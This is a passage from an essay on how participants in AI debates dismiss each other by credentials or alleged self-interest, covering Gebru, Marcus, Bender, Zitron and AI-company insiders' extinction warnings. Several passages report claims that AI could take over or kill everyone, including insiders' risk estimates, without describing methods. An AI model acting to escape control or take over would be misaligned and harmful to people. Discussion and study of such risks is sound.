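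Managers at Google told Gebru in November to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. WIRED (2021) reports that she didn't know who had objected, and that she titled her written answer "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". When Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, emailed to ask whether the paper had been dealt with, Gebru complained on Twitter of "censorship and intimidation". MIT Technology Review (2020) wrote that Google forced her out on 2 December. The company said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal.

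Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which he later published. He wrote that the reviewers had received the paper only a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research". He said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias but didn't discuss recent attempts to reduce it.

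Bender replied that she was open to adding references to the paper, which already had 128. Karen Hao, who read a draft for *MIT Technology Review*, found that it did mention work on cheaper models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher who had also criticised LeCun in June, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

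Dean's two objections were about the paper's content, so others could check them. He did not call Gebru unqualified, and said that Google had approved dozens of papers by her and her Google co-authors. His objection about energy had merit. The paper cited other researchers' estimate of the emissions from one training method that required an especially large amount of computation, and in 2021 Dean, David Patterson and colleagues calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high for Google's equipment. But they published that figure months after the dispute, and it relied on details that outsiders did not have.

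Google's request that employees take their names off the paper is harder to defend. The usual remedy for a thin literature review is to add the missing references. Removing names would not do that, but it would distance the company from criticism of a technology at the core of its business. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had told some researchers to "strike a positive tone". FAccT's referees accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Referees can be too kind to work that suits their field, but Google did not control their decision.

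Google could have said that it did not want its name on the paper, as any employer may. Instead it cited a "bar for publication", which presented a company's decision as a scientific one when few people outside Google could read the paper and judge. Google did not question Gebru's credentials, so this was not gatekeeping in the strict sense. The effect was much the same, because the company tried to keep an argument out of the discussion on grounds that would, at most, have justified asking for revisions.

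### Hinton's comparison

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google and began to warn about AI. CNN asked him about earlier critics at the company, such as Gebru. He called their concerns "rather different" from his and said they "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Hinton's remark may have been ungracious towards Gebru, who had lost her job, but it was not a credential charge. He compared two dangers without saying that she lacked the training to judge them or that her findings were wrong. Such a comparison depends on how likely each danger is, how many people it would hurt and what anybody can do about it. Someone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people will count eight million expected deaths, while someone who thinks the chance is zero will count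 none and put wrongful arrests first. They can argue about that probability without mentioning anyone's credentials. Hinton's ranking also doesn't settle how to divide the work, since a smaller problem may be easier to solve.

AI ethicists also rank problems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a "distraction argument" that the focus on extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. This argument rests on a factual claim about where those resources would otherwise go, which somebody could test by tracking grants. They also describe a "scoping argument" from the other direction, that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to implement. This comes closer to saying that ethicists aren't technical, but it criticises their proposals, and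 an ethicist can answer it with a more precise proposal.

### How each side treats the other's methods

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by vocabulary. Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

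The division is real but less stark than that figure suggests. By the same sorting, 2,328 of those 4,564 people, or 51%, had a mixture of safety and ethics terms in their work. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the division between the camps. Co-authorship also measures only who works together, and researchers can respect each other's methods without ever writing a paper together.

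Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scoring also catches papers that had no reason to discuss them. A study of bias in mortgage decisions, for example, has little reason to mention runaway superintelligence.

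Open hostility was rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found "radical confrontation" in 1.48% of the ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of the safety papers (about 6). One of their examples from the ethics side argues that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is an objection to a premise rather than to anyone's competence. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, 40% against 25%, though usually in passing. The classification is also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored a sample themselves, agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

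*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether researchers respect other people's methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, asking about research with human participants, such as interviews, field studies and experiments on users. They grouped people by discipline, so their results don't compare safety with ethics. The 32 technical researchers valued human studies less than the 26 "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it.

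The two groups differed modestly. For serious, present-day risks, the sociotechnical group rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. The technical group also favoured human studies, but by 0.32 points less. For minor future risks, the same statistical model estimates that the sociotechnical group had almost no preference and the technical group slightly favoured the alternatives.

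Some interviewees expressed doubts about competence. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers, but also suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academia because they thought much of the good research had come from elsewhere. A policy specialist called existing experiments on how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", a criticism of particular studies that may well be right. A woman who works on theory said that if she ran human studies, colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research".

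These 17 people had volunteered, and Bo and colleagues say that the researchers most sceptical of human studies were probably missing. Everyone on the team does such studies, so they have some interest in finding that the work is undervalued. The interviews suggest that cost also deters technical researchers from using human participants. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000.

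## Sceptics from outside machine learning

People who doubt that AI is as capable as its makers claim also hear that they don't understand it. They include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded an AI company; Emily Bender, the linguist who wrote about "stochastic parrots" with Timnit Gebru; and Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations agency and writes an angry, widely read newsletter about the technology industry. Some of them know more about machine learning than others, and some of their arguments require more knowledge of it.

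### LeCun and Marcus

In 2018 Marcus published a critique of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He argued that researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks people can. Yann LeCun called the paper "mostly wrong", a blunt criticism, but one directed at the paper rather than at Marcus.

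In September 2022 LeCun questioned Marcus's credentials while discussing people who want to add symbolic reasoning, which works by explicit rules, to neural networks. He gave Marcus as the typical case. According to ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said that Marcus was a psychologist and "not an AI person", and that Marcus had done good experimental work but had "never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI".

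This was false. ZDNET added a correction to the interview listing five peer-reviewed articles Marcus had sent in, two of them from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Marcus replied the next day in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), pointing to neural network experiments he had published in 1998 and to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He had written many of his recent AI papers with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in LeCun's department at New York University. He had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a company that Uber bought in 2016. *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (Joyner, 2017) reports that he then launched Uber's AI laboratory.

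LeCun could have truthfully made a narrower charge, that most of the five articles are about common-sense reasoning rather than training networks and that Marcus has not built any of the leading systems. But that would have been a much weaker reason to ignore him. LeCun also did not apply the test of peer review to himself. He was giving the interview to promote a proposal he had posted online for comments, which he told ZDNET was "not a scientific paper in the usual sense".

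The charge is odd mainly because the two men agreed on so much. LeCun said in the same interview that large language models were "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, and that nobody could reach the moon by building a ladder. Marcus had used the same image about deep learning in *The New Yorker* in 2012. He listed seven such parallels and complained that LeCun had given him no credit. Some are close, but others are weak. For instance, he matched LeCun's view that reinforcement learning will never be enough with his own remark that it is misleading to credit such systems with learning concepts.

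LeCun has since become more emphatic. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." His new company has raised over $1 billion to work on a different approach, so he has an interest in the bet failing. Still, his agreement is better evidence for Marcus's view than an ally's would be, since nobody suspects LeCun of following Marcus.

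### Generalisation beyond the training data

Marcus's main argument is that neural networks do well on cases like the ones they learned from but become unreliable on different ones. Researchers call such a systematic difference "distribution shift".

Suppose a network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every number in its training data is even and so ends in 0. The network can get every example right by copying the first three digits and always writing 0 at the end. If it learns this rule, it will answer 1010 when given 1011. A person who saw the same examples would probably conclude that the task was to copy all four digits. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so something in the learner must determine which one it learns.

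Marcus thinks that people are born with some of this structure and that AI systems need something similar. He said in a later interview, which Hi-Network's *AI critic Gary Marcus* reproduces, that LeCun would like everything to be learned. He found this ironic because LeCun's greatest contribution to AI, the convolutional network, has a useful built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture.

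How people generalise is a question for psychology, so on that part of the argument Marcus is the expert and LeCun the outsider. Anybody who can run the experiment can find out whether a particular network generalises. The hardest part is predicting how far broader training data can make up for a failure to generalise. An engineer can fix the copying network by adding odd numbers to its training data, and a company that trains on enough of the world's text and pictures may leave few situations that are truly new. Experience of training large networks helps in judging how far this will go, so here LeCun's background counts for more than Marcus's. But LeCun doesn't think it will go far enough, which is awkward for anyone who used his authority against Marcus.

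### Bender on form and meaning

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Bender's most famous opponent, answered the parrots paper on Twitter with "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He did not question her training. According to Tyson, in *LLM? More Like "Limited" Language Model*, Bender thinks he totally missed the point. But his joke contains the argument that people also produce likely words based on what they have heard, so the label doesn't separate them from machines. To answer it, Bender needs to name a difference between people and machines, and she had already proposed one.

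New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot* centres on a 2020 paper in which the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It manages small talk well, but then a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no way to work out what would help.

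Bender and Koller argue that a system which learns only from form cannot learn meaning. They use "form" for the signals of language and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to get across.

Linguists and philosophers study what meaning is and how people acquire it, so someone who told Bender to leave those questions to engineers would have the wrong field. The charge would also be weak on the technical side, since the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emily M. Bender* lists her as director of a master's programme in computational linguistics and an affiliate of her university's computer science school, although TIME reports that she doesn't consider herself an AI researcher. She does ask for some trust as a linguist. Her slides for *What we can do with what we know about how language works* (Bender, 2024) open with the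 line "I'm a linguist, so I know how language works…" and go on to her doctorate and her work on computer grammars. These credentials are a fair reason to trust her about language, but less of a reason to trust her about what a machine will be able to do.

Bender's argument is about whether language models understand meaning, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction about what they can do. A language model has read many accounts of bears and sticks and can give usable advice about both. Bender can reply that the model still doesn't understand the advice, and the octopus story gives a reason to think so. But a person facing the bear wants to know whether the advice works. If a system without understanding can do most of what a system with it does, her conclusion may be correct and still do little to reassure people worried about jobs or dangerous machines.

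Sometimes she does make a claim about performance. She told TIME that anyone who expects a system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data" is "expecting magic". Whether this is true depends on what counts as "stuff". A program that has learned to add can give the sum of two numbers that no one has added before. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a February 2026 article by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is hostile to claims of general intelligence but acknowledges that language models have in some cases correctly solved open problems in mathematics. The solutions were presumably not in the training data, even if all the methods were. Her remark is defensible if she means that a model can't know a fact it has no way to infer, but it is too strong as a limit on what models can work out.

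### Zitron on company finances

Zitron has the least training of the three in the subjects he writes about. He argues that the AI industry is a financial bubble and that its products have stopped improving. Longreads (2025) notes that he still works as a publicist, mostly for technology clients, including some in AI.

The charge against Ed Zitron is that he can't do the analysis. Juho Snellman, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, called Zitron's economic analysis "absolute trash" and wrote that he had once thought Zitron "totally incompetent at it". Snellman had since decided that the errors were deliberate, because they were all in the same direction. Luu's long 2026 review, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, quotes these comments.

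Zitron has answered critics of this kind in general terms. In a Reddit comment that Luu reprints, he says that he did not earn his "stripes" as an analyst or a reporter at a big outlet, that people who did earn them resent him for it, and that his own work is thorough. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he complains that critics have to prove themselves constantly while optimists don't, and says that he owns no stocks and has not bet against any.

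He would have a good case if his critics objected only to his career. Working out whether a company is making money requires its accounts and careful arithmetic. Building neural networks is no better training for this than working in public relations, so "you don't build these systems" would be a poor answer to him.

But several critics checked his work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee went through a spreadsheet in which Zitron added up the AI company Anthropic's revenue for 2025. Zitron had got $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's figures. Lee found mistakes that anyone could have found with a calendar: the spreadsheet left out 1 to 10 February, counted 1 to 10 March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and skipped the rest of October. Correcting the dates removed the discrepancy.

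Luu, a programmer who used to work at Google, looked at a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in both 2024 and 2025, reaching $201 billion in 2025, and rose 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini, its AI model, was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million. As Luu points out, Zitron's claim about Gemini also conflicts with his claim that Google no longer knew how to grow, since a company desperate enough to push AI into everything could easily have given Gemini more users.

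Zitron's financial case also depends on technical claims, which are further from what he knows, because a product that keeps improving may eventually earn back its costs. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he said that AI models might get a repeated task wrong ten times, a hundred or three hundred, and "You literally don't know because that's probability." This is backwards, because probability lets us estimate how often a model fails. If someone runs the task 900 times and the model fails 90 times, the error rate is about 10%, with a margin of roughly two percentage points either way. An introductory statistics course would have prevented this mistake, so it is one of the few places in this dispute where a critic could point to missing training and also show the error that resulted.

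None of this rules out a financial bubble in AI. Luu acknowledges that some AI companies may yet fail, and he expects his own review to contain errors.

### Marcus's predictions

Sceptics have increasingly turned to bets. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer explains that he made his February 2026 offer because he saw no other way to get anybody to take scepticism seriously. Marcus has been offering bets for longer. In June 2022, he and Wadhwa used *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* to challenge Musk over his claims about AGI.

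| Date | Marcus's claim or wager | Terms | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning has "little to offer" on common-sense reasoning | None | Too strong |
| February 2020 | Expecting reasoning to emerge from ever more text is "like waiting for a miracle" | None | Disputed |
| April 2024 | AI will not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | $1 million offered to Musk, who did not respond | Correct |
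| End of 2024 | AI will not manage 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 against $20,000, with judges | Open |
| September 2026 | AI will not be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | $1 million offered to Musk, who did not respond | Open |

Marcus's clearest success is his 2024 forecast. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "around the end of next year". Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake against Musk's forecast tenfold. Marcus scored the result himself, but his opponents' statements support him. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", and Brockman was talking about AGI, a lower bar than Musk's. Musk owned an AI company and Marcus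 did not, so judging by credentials would have favoured the wrong forecast. Marcus's forecast was also an easy one, since Musk's was extreme.

Marcus made the one wager that somebody accepted with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the deadline, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only when

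2,000*p* > 20,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10/11, about 91%.

Marcus could therefore take the bet even if he thought success likely, as long as he put the chance below 91%. One of his readers observed that three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize. Failing all three would leave only seven, so AI has to manage at least one of them. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. If he wins, the result will be strong evidence against Brundage's confidence but weaker evidence that Marcus is a better forecaster than other people.

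Marcus's older claims have done worse. Language models are deep-learning systems, and they now answer many everyday questions that need common sense, although Brockman himself cites a colleague's remark that they still struggle with "some very dumb problems". The claim about reasoning is harder to judge. Models reason well enough to solve some open problems, but companies no longer rely only on more text. They also train models by trial and error and let them run code and correct it. Marcus can say that these are the kind of additions he asked for, and his opponents can say that he expected progress to stall and it didn't. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is also hard to judge, because the title gives no date and no measure of what would count as a wall.

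Some of Marcus's objections still stand. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he says that AI systems still make things up, which is true even though they have improved. He and LeCun still hold that scale alone will not produce general intelligence, and nobody has shown otherwise. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue, correctly, that a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, doesn't establish that a system can cope with unfamiliar tasks. But when they describe the models as "statistical approximations" of intelligence, they come close to the fault that Barnett and his co-authors found in Yudkowsky: a theory that would fit any result. A system that handled every new task well could still be a statistical approximation. Their objection can be tested only where they say which tasks the systems will fail.

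### Why a failed prediction counts

A missing degree and a failed prediction can both lower a reader's trust, but not by the same amount. Take some invented numbers. Suppose half of all good forecasters of AI lack a degree in the subject, and 80% of bad ones do. Learning that someone has no degree then multiplies the odds that they are a bad forecaster by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Now suppose someone makes five predictions with 95% confidence and three of them fail. If that confidence was justified, the chance of exactly this result is

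10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0011,

whereas for someone who was only tossing a coin it is 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.31. The failures multiply the odds that the person was guessing by nearly 280.

The real figure would be smaller, because predictions are rarely independent. If someone bases five of them on the assumption that AI progress will stop, they can all fail together. Whatever the exact figures, a prediction tests the understanding that a degree only suggests, and the forecaster can't change the answer once the outcome is known. Zitron's extreme confidence makes his failed predictions worse. Luu writes that someone so certain should almost never be wrong.

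The fairness of a track record depends on who compiles it. A Reddit user on a forum for AI enthusiasts said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu left the prediction out because almost any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. To avoid choosing only bad examples, he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions and then read the posts himself. This is better than picking predictions from memory, but it still leaves the selection to ChatGPT, which Zitron's readers have little reason to trust.

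Optimists can also do badly on this test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, but when Luu had earlier checked them, he put the figure at 7%. A bad record also does not refute an argument. Luu notes that a person can be wrong for good reasons or right for bad ones, so he examined Zitron's reasoning too and found it no better than the forecasts.

### Sceptics as accusers

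Marcus and Zitron have both themselves accused others of lacking credentials. In an interview with KNPR (2025), Zitron said that many technology journalists "aren't educated" in how to investigate the industry or understand "the basic economics". That may be true of some of them, but it is an odd charge from someone who resents being told that he took the wrong route into the business. Zitron's defenders have used a related tactic on Luu, falsely accusing him of working for the chip maker Nvidia.

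In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in early 2026, Marcus blamed people who warn that AGI is near for helping the companies they fear. He quoted at length from Casey Mock, whom he called "always insightful". Mock wrote that these people's way of thinking was closer to Harry Potter fan fiction "than to actual research and policy", and mentioned that Yudkowsky had written some. Mock's remark invites readers to dismiss an argument because of what else its author has published. Marcus had called roughly the same thing a "potshot" when LeCun did it to him. Yampolskiy, on the other side of the dispute, has also made such charges and objected to them.

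Mock's passage also makes two criticisms unrelated to fan fiction. He says the group's forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception", which somebody could check by listing them. He also says they expected people in power to respond sensibly to careful arguments, so they failed to foresee an official like Pete Hegseth, who pressed Anthropic to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. If that is right, it is a serious gap in their reasoning, and Marcus could have quoted that criticism without the rest of the passage.

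## Warnings from inside the field and the charge of self-interest

Rodney Brooks's remark that the people who warned about AI did not work in it was already out of date in 2017, and after May 2023 nobody could seriously repeat it. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, where he had worked for a decade, to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he had helped invent. Hinton, then 75, said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

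On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, did not. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

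The statement contained no reasoning, so its signatories were asking for trust. Critics could still examine their records. Hinton, for example, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. But telling Hinton that he didn't know how neural networks work made little sense, and critics began to ask what the company heads stood to gain. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which means gaining control over the rules meant to restrain their own industry.

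### The letter and the resignation of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and that all of them came from companies that build the most advanced models. A few days later the programmer Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as one of them.

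The headline of 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign that as a precaution.

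The warnings in September were much starker. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, and *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

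Coxon was reporting his colleagues' beliefs as well as giving his own view of the danger. He is a good witness to what they believe, because he worked among them and two of them confirmed it. His word counts for less on the danger itself, because neither he nor Hubinger showed how they had arrived at their estimates. A reader cannot derive Hubinger's 10% any more than Yudkowsky's 99.5%. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Musk had asked American governors to trust him for the same reason in 2017, though Coxon and his colleagues had a much better claim to have understood what they saw.

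The signatories also work for a small group of companies, often with one another, so by Goldman's condition much of their agreement may add little evidence.

### From competence to motive

In a May 2026 interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun had already advised the public, "Don't listen to CEOs," saying they have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. He added that AI researchers had a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. This second argument is better because it concerns researchers' track record, so it also applies to those who have nothing to sell.

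David Sacks made the fullest case that the warnings were a bid for favourable rules. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The same article reports that a few months earlier he had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said companies had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence.

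In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Sacks replied on X on the 13th. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him telling the two men to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He pointed out that they could face enormous legal claims if somebody used their products in a damaging cyberattack. If they made their preferred regulations a condition of slowing down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The investor Michael Burry made a similar argument. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he said a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors, and talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to go public.

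Setting motive aside, Sacks also argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow down whenever they like without asking Washington. But a company that slows down alone may only hand its lead to a rival. Marks said developers continue despite the risk partly because they believe they are racing others who are less responsible. How long a company could pause without losing its lead depends on how close its rivals are. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on Sacks's side, says that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI could pause for about four months, which would help but probably not be enough to solve a problem for which Hubinger says there is no plan.

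Cal Newport, who had criticised Yudkowsky's book the year before, replied to the Anthropic employees with an argument about AI. He repeated in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and added that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough and that companies avoid the technical difficulties by assuming their models will solve them. A reader objected that early in 2026 the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, and that by September they had "completely solved" it. Even if "completely solved" is too strong, improvement on that scale is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the missing inventions are far away, though it doesn't show that they aren't needed.

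Newport thought OpenAI might have wanted impressive results before selling shares, but conversations with people connected to the companies had persuaded him that belief in futurist ideas explained more of their recklessness than money did. He called them "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". His view is hard to reconcile with the charge that the warnings are a sales technique, because it implies that the employees mean what they say.

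### How interest differs from ignorance

What ignorant people say has little connection with the facts, whichever side they take. People with a stake in the issue may know the facts well, but they might have said the same thing if the facts were different.

Suppose an informed researcher with nothing to gain always tells the public either that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. To use invented numbers, she warns in 80% of the cases in which it is dangerous and 10% of those in which it is safe. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Now suppose she profits from alarm, and so also warns in half the cases in which she would otherwise have reassured people. She then warns in 90% of the dangerous cases and 55% of the safe ones, so her warning multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. A researcher who has nothing to gain but decides by coin toss half the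 time warns in 65% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the safe ones, so her warning multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

| Researcher | A warning multiplies the odds of danger by | A reassurance divides the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, nothing to gain | 8 | 4.5 |
| Informed, profits from alarm | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Guessing half the time, nothing to gain | 2.2 | 2 |

A researcher who is guessing is less credible whatever she says, but one who profits from alarm is less credible only when she warns of danger. Her reassurances are as credible as they would be without the profit. A critic who accuses someone of self-interest therefore has to say whether that interest favors alarm or reassurance.

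Neither a lack of credentials nor self-interest determines whether an argument is sound. Stuart Russell's reasoning about machines with a fixed objective would be no weaker if he owned shares in Anthropic, though his readers would have more reason to check whether he had left out evidence.

### Which way the money points

LeCun, Sacks and Burry all assume that AI companies profit from alarm. The companies may, since investors might pay more for a share in a technology that sounds all-powerful. But a chief executive who says that his product could kill everyone also invites lawsuits and strict laws, and makes customers nervous. Townhall's columnist cites a report that Anthropic's share prospectus will list public backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Sacks himself wrote that the market punishes models that behave unpredictably.

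Marks thought that money worked against caution, and in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) he names "commercial incentives" and the AI race as the reasons developers keep building. He also says that senior employees worry more. This could reflect either knowledge or self-interest, because senior people know more about the models and usually own more of the company.

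Sacks found the companies' behaviour suspicious in itself. *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, from Asianet Newsable, reports his complaint that it "doesn't make sense" for Amodei to run such a company if he thinks the technology will end humanity. It is fair to ask Amodei about this, because people usually avoid doing what they believe will kill them. His conduct is some evidence that he doesn't believe it, or thinks the chance is small. Coxon offered another explanation, that people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That belief could be sincere and still be convenient for them. Under either explanation, the warning could still be true, just as a smoker can be right that smoking kills.

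Some of those who issued warnings gave up money to do so. Hinton left a well-paid job, although at 75 he had less to lose than a younger man. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills notes that researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested.

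Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial reason to make AI sound powerful. But someone trying to profit from advertising Anthropic would have waited two months. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, which people doubted when they called the warnings a marketing stunt, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about what competition would make it do later.

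Coxon's critics then proposed other motives. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". In *Follow the Power*, the commentator amuse defended Sacks by tracing donations. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, is associated with a fund that supports several groups campaigning on AI risk. People from such groups were among the first to spread Coxon's posts. Coxon had also received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme financed by another early investor's foundation. He said he had not worked with anyone.

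The commentator admits that the scholarship and a fellowship Coxon held "fit either story", so they are not evidence for either. A donor who feared AI would support the same campaigners as one who wanted to protect an investment. Some of those campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, which would be unlikely to enrich an owner of Anthropic.

The same essay makes a better point, that "sincerity is not the test" and people should ask what the proposed rules would do. Anyone can examine this without guessing at motives. Townhall's columnist argues, for instance, that an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic and ruinous for a start-up with a budget of $10 million. The columnist's further claim that approvals based on model size would favour Anthropic is less convincing, since a rule covering only the largest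 models would not apply to most start-ups. A rule can also both favour big companies and make AI safer, so legislators would still have to weigh the two effects.

### Why nobody qualifies

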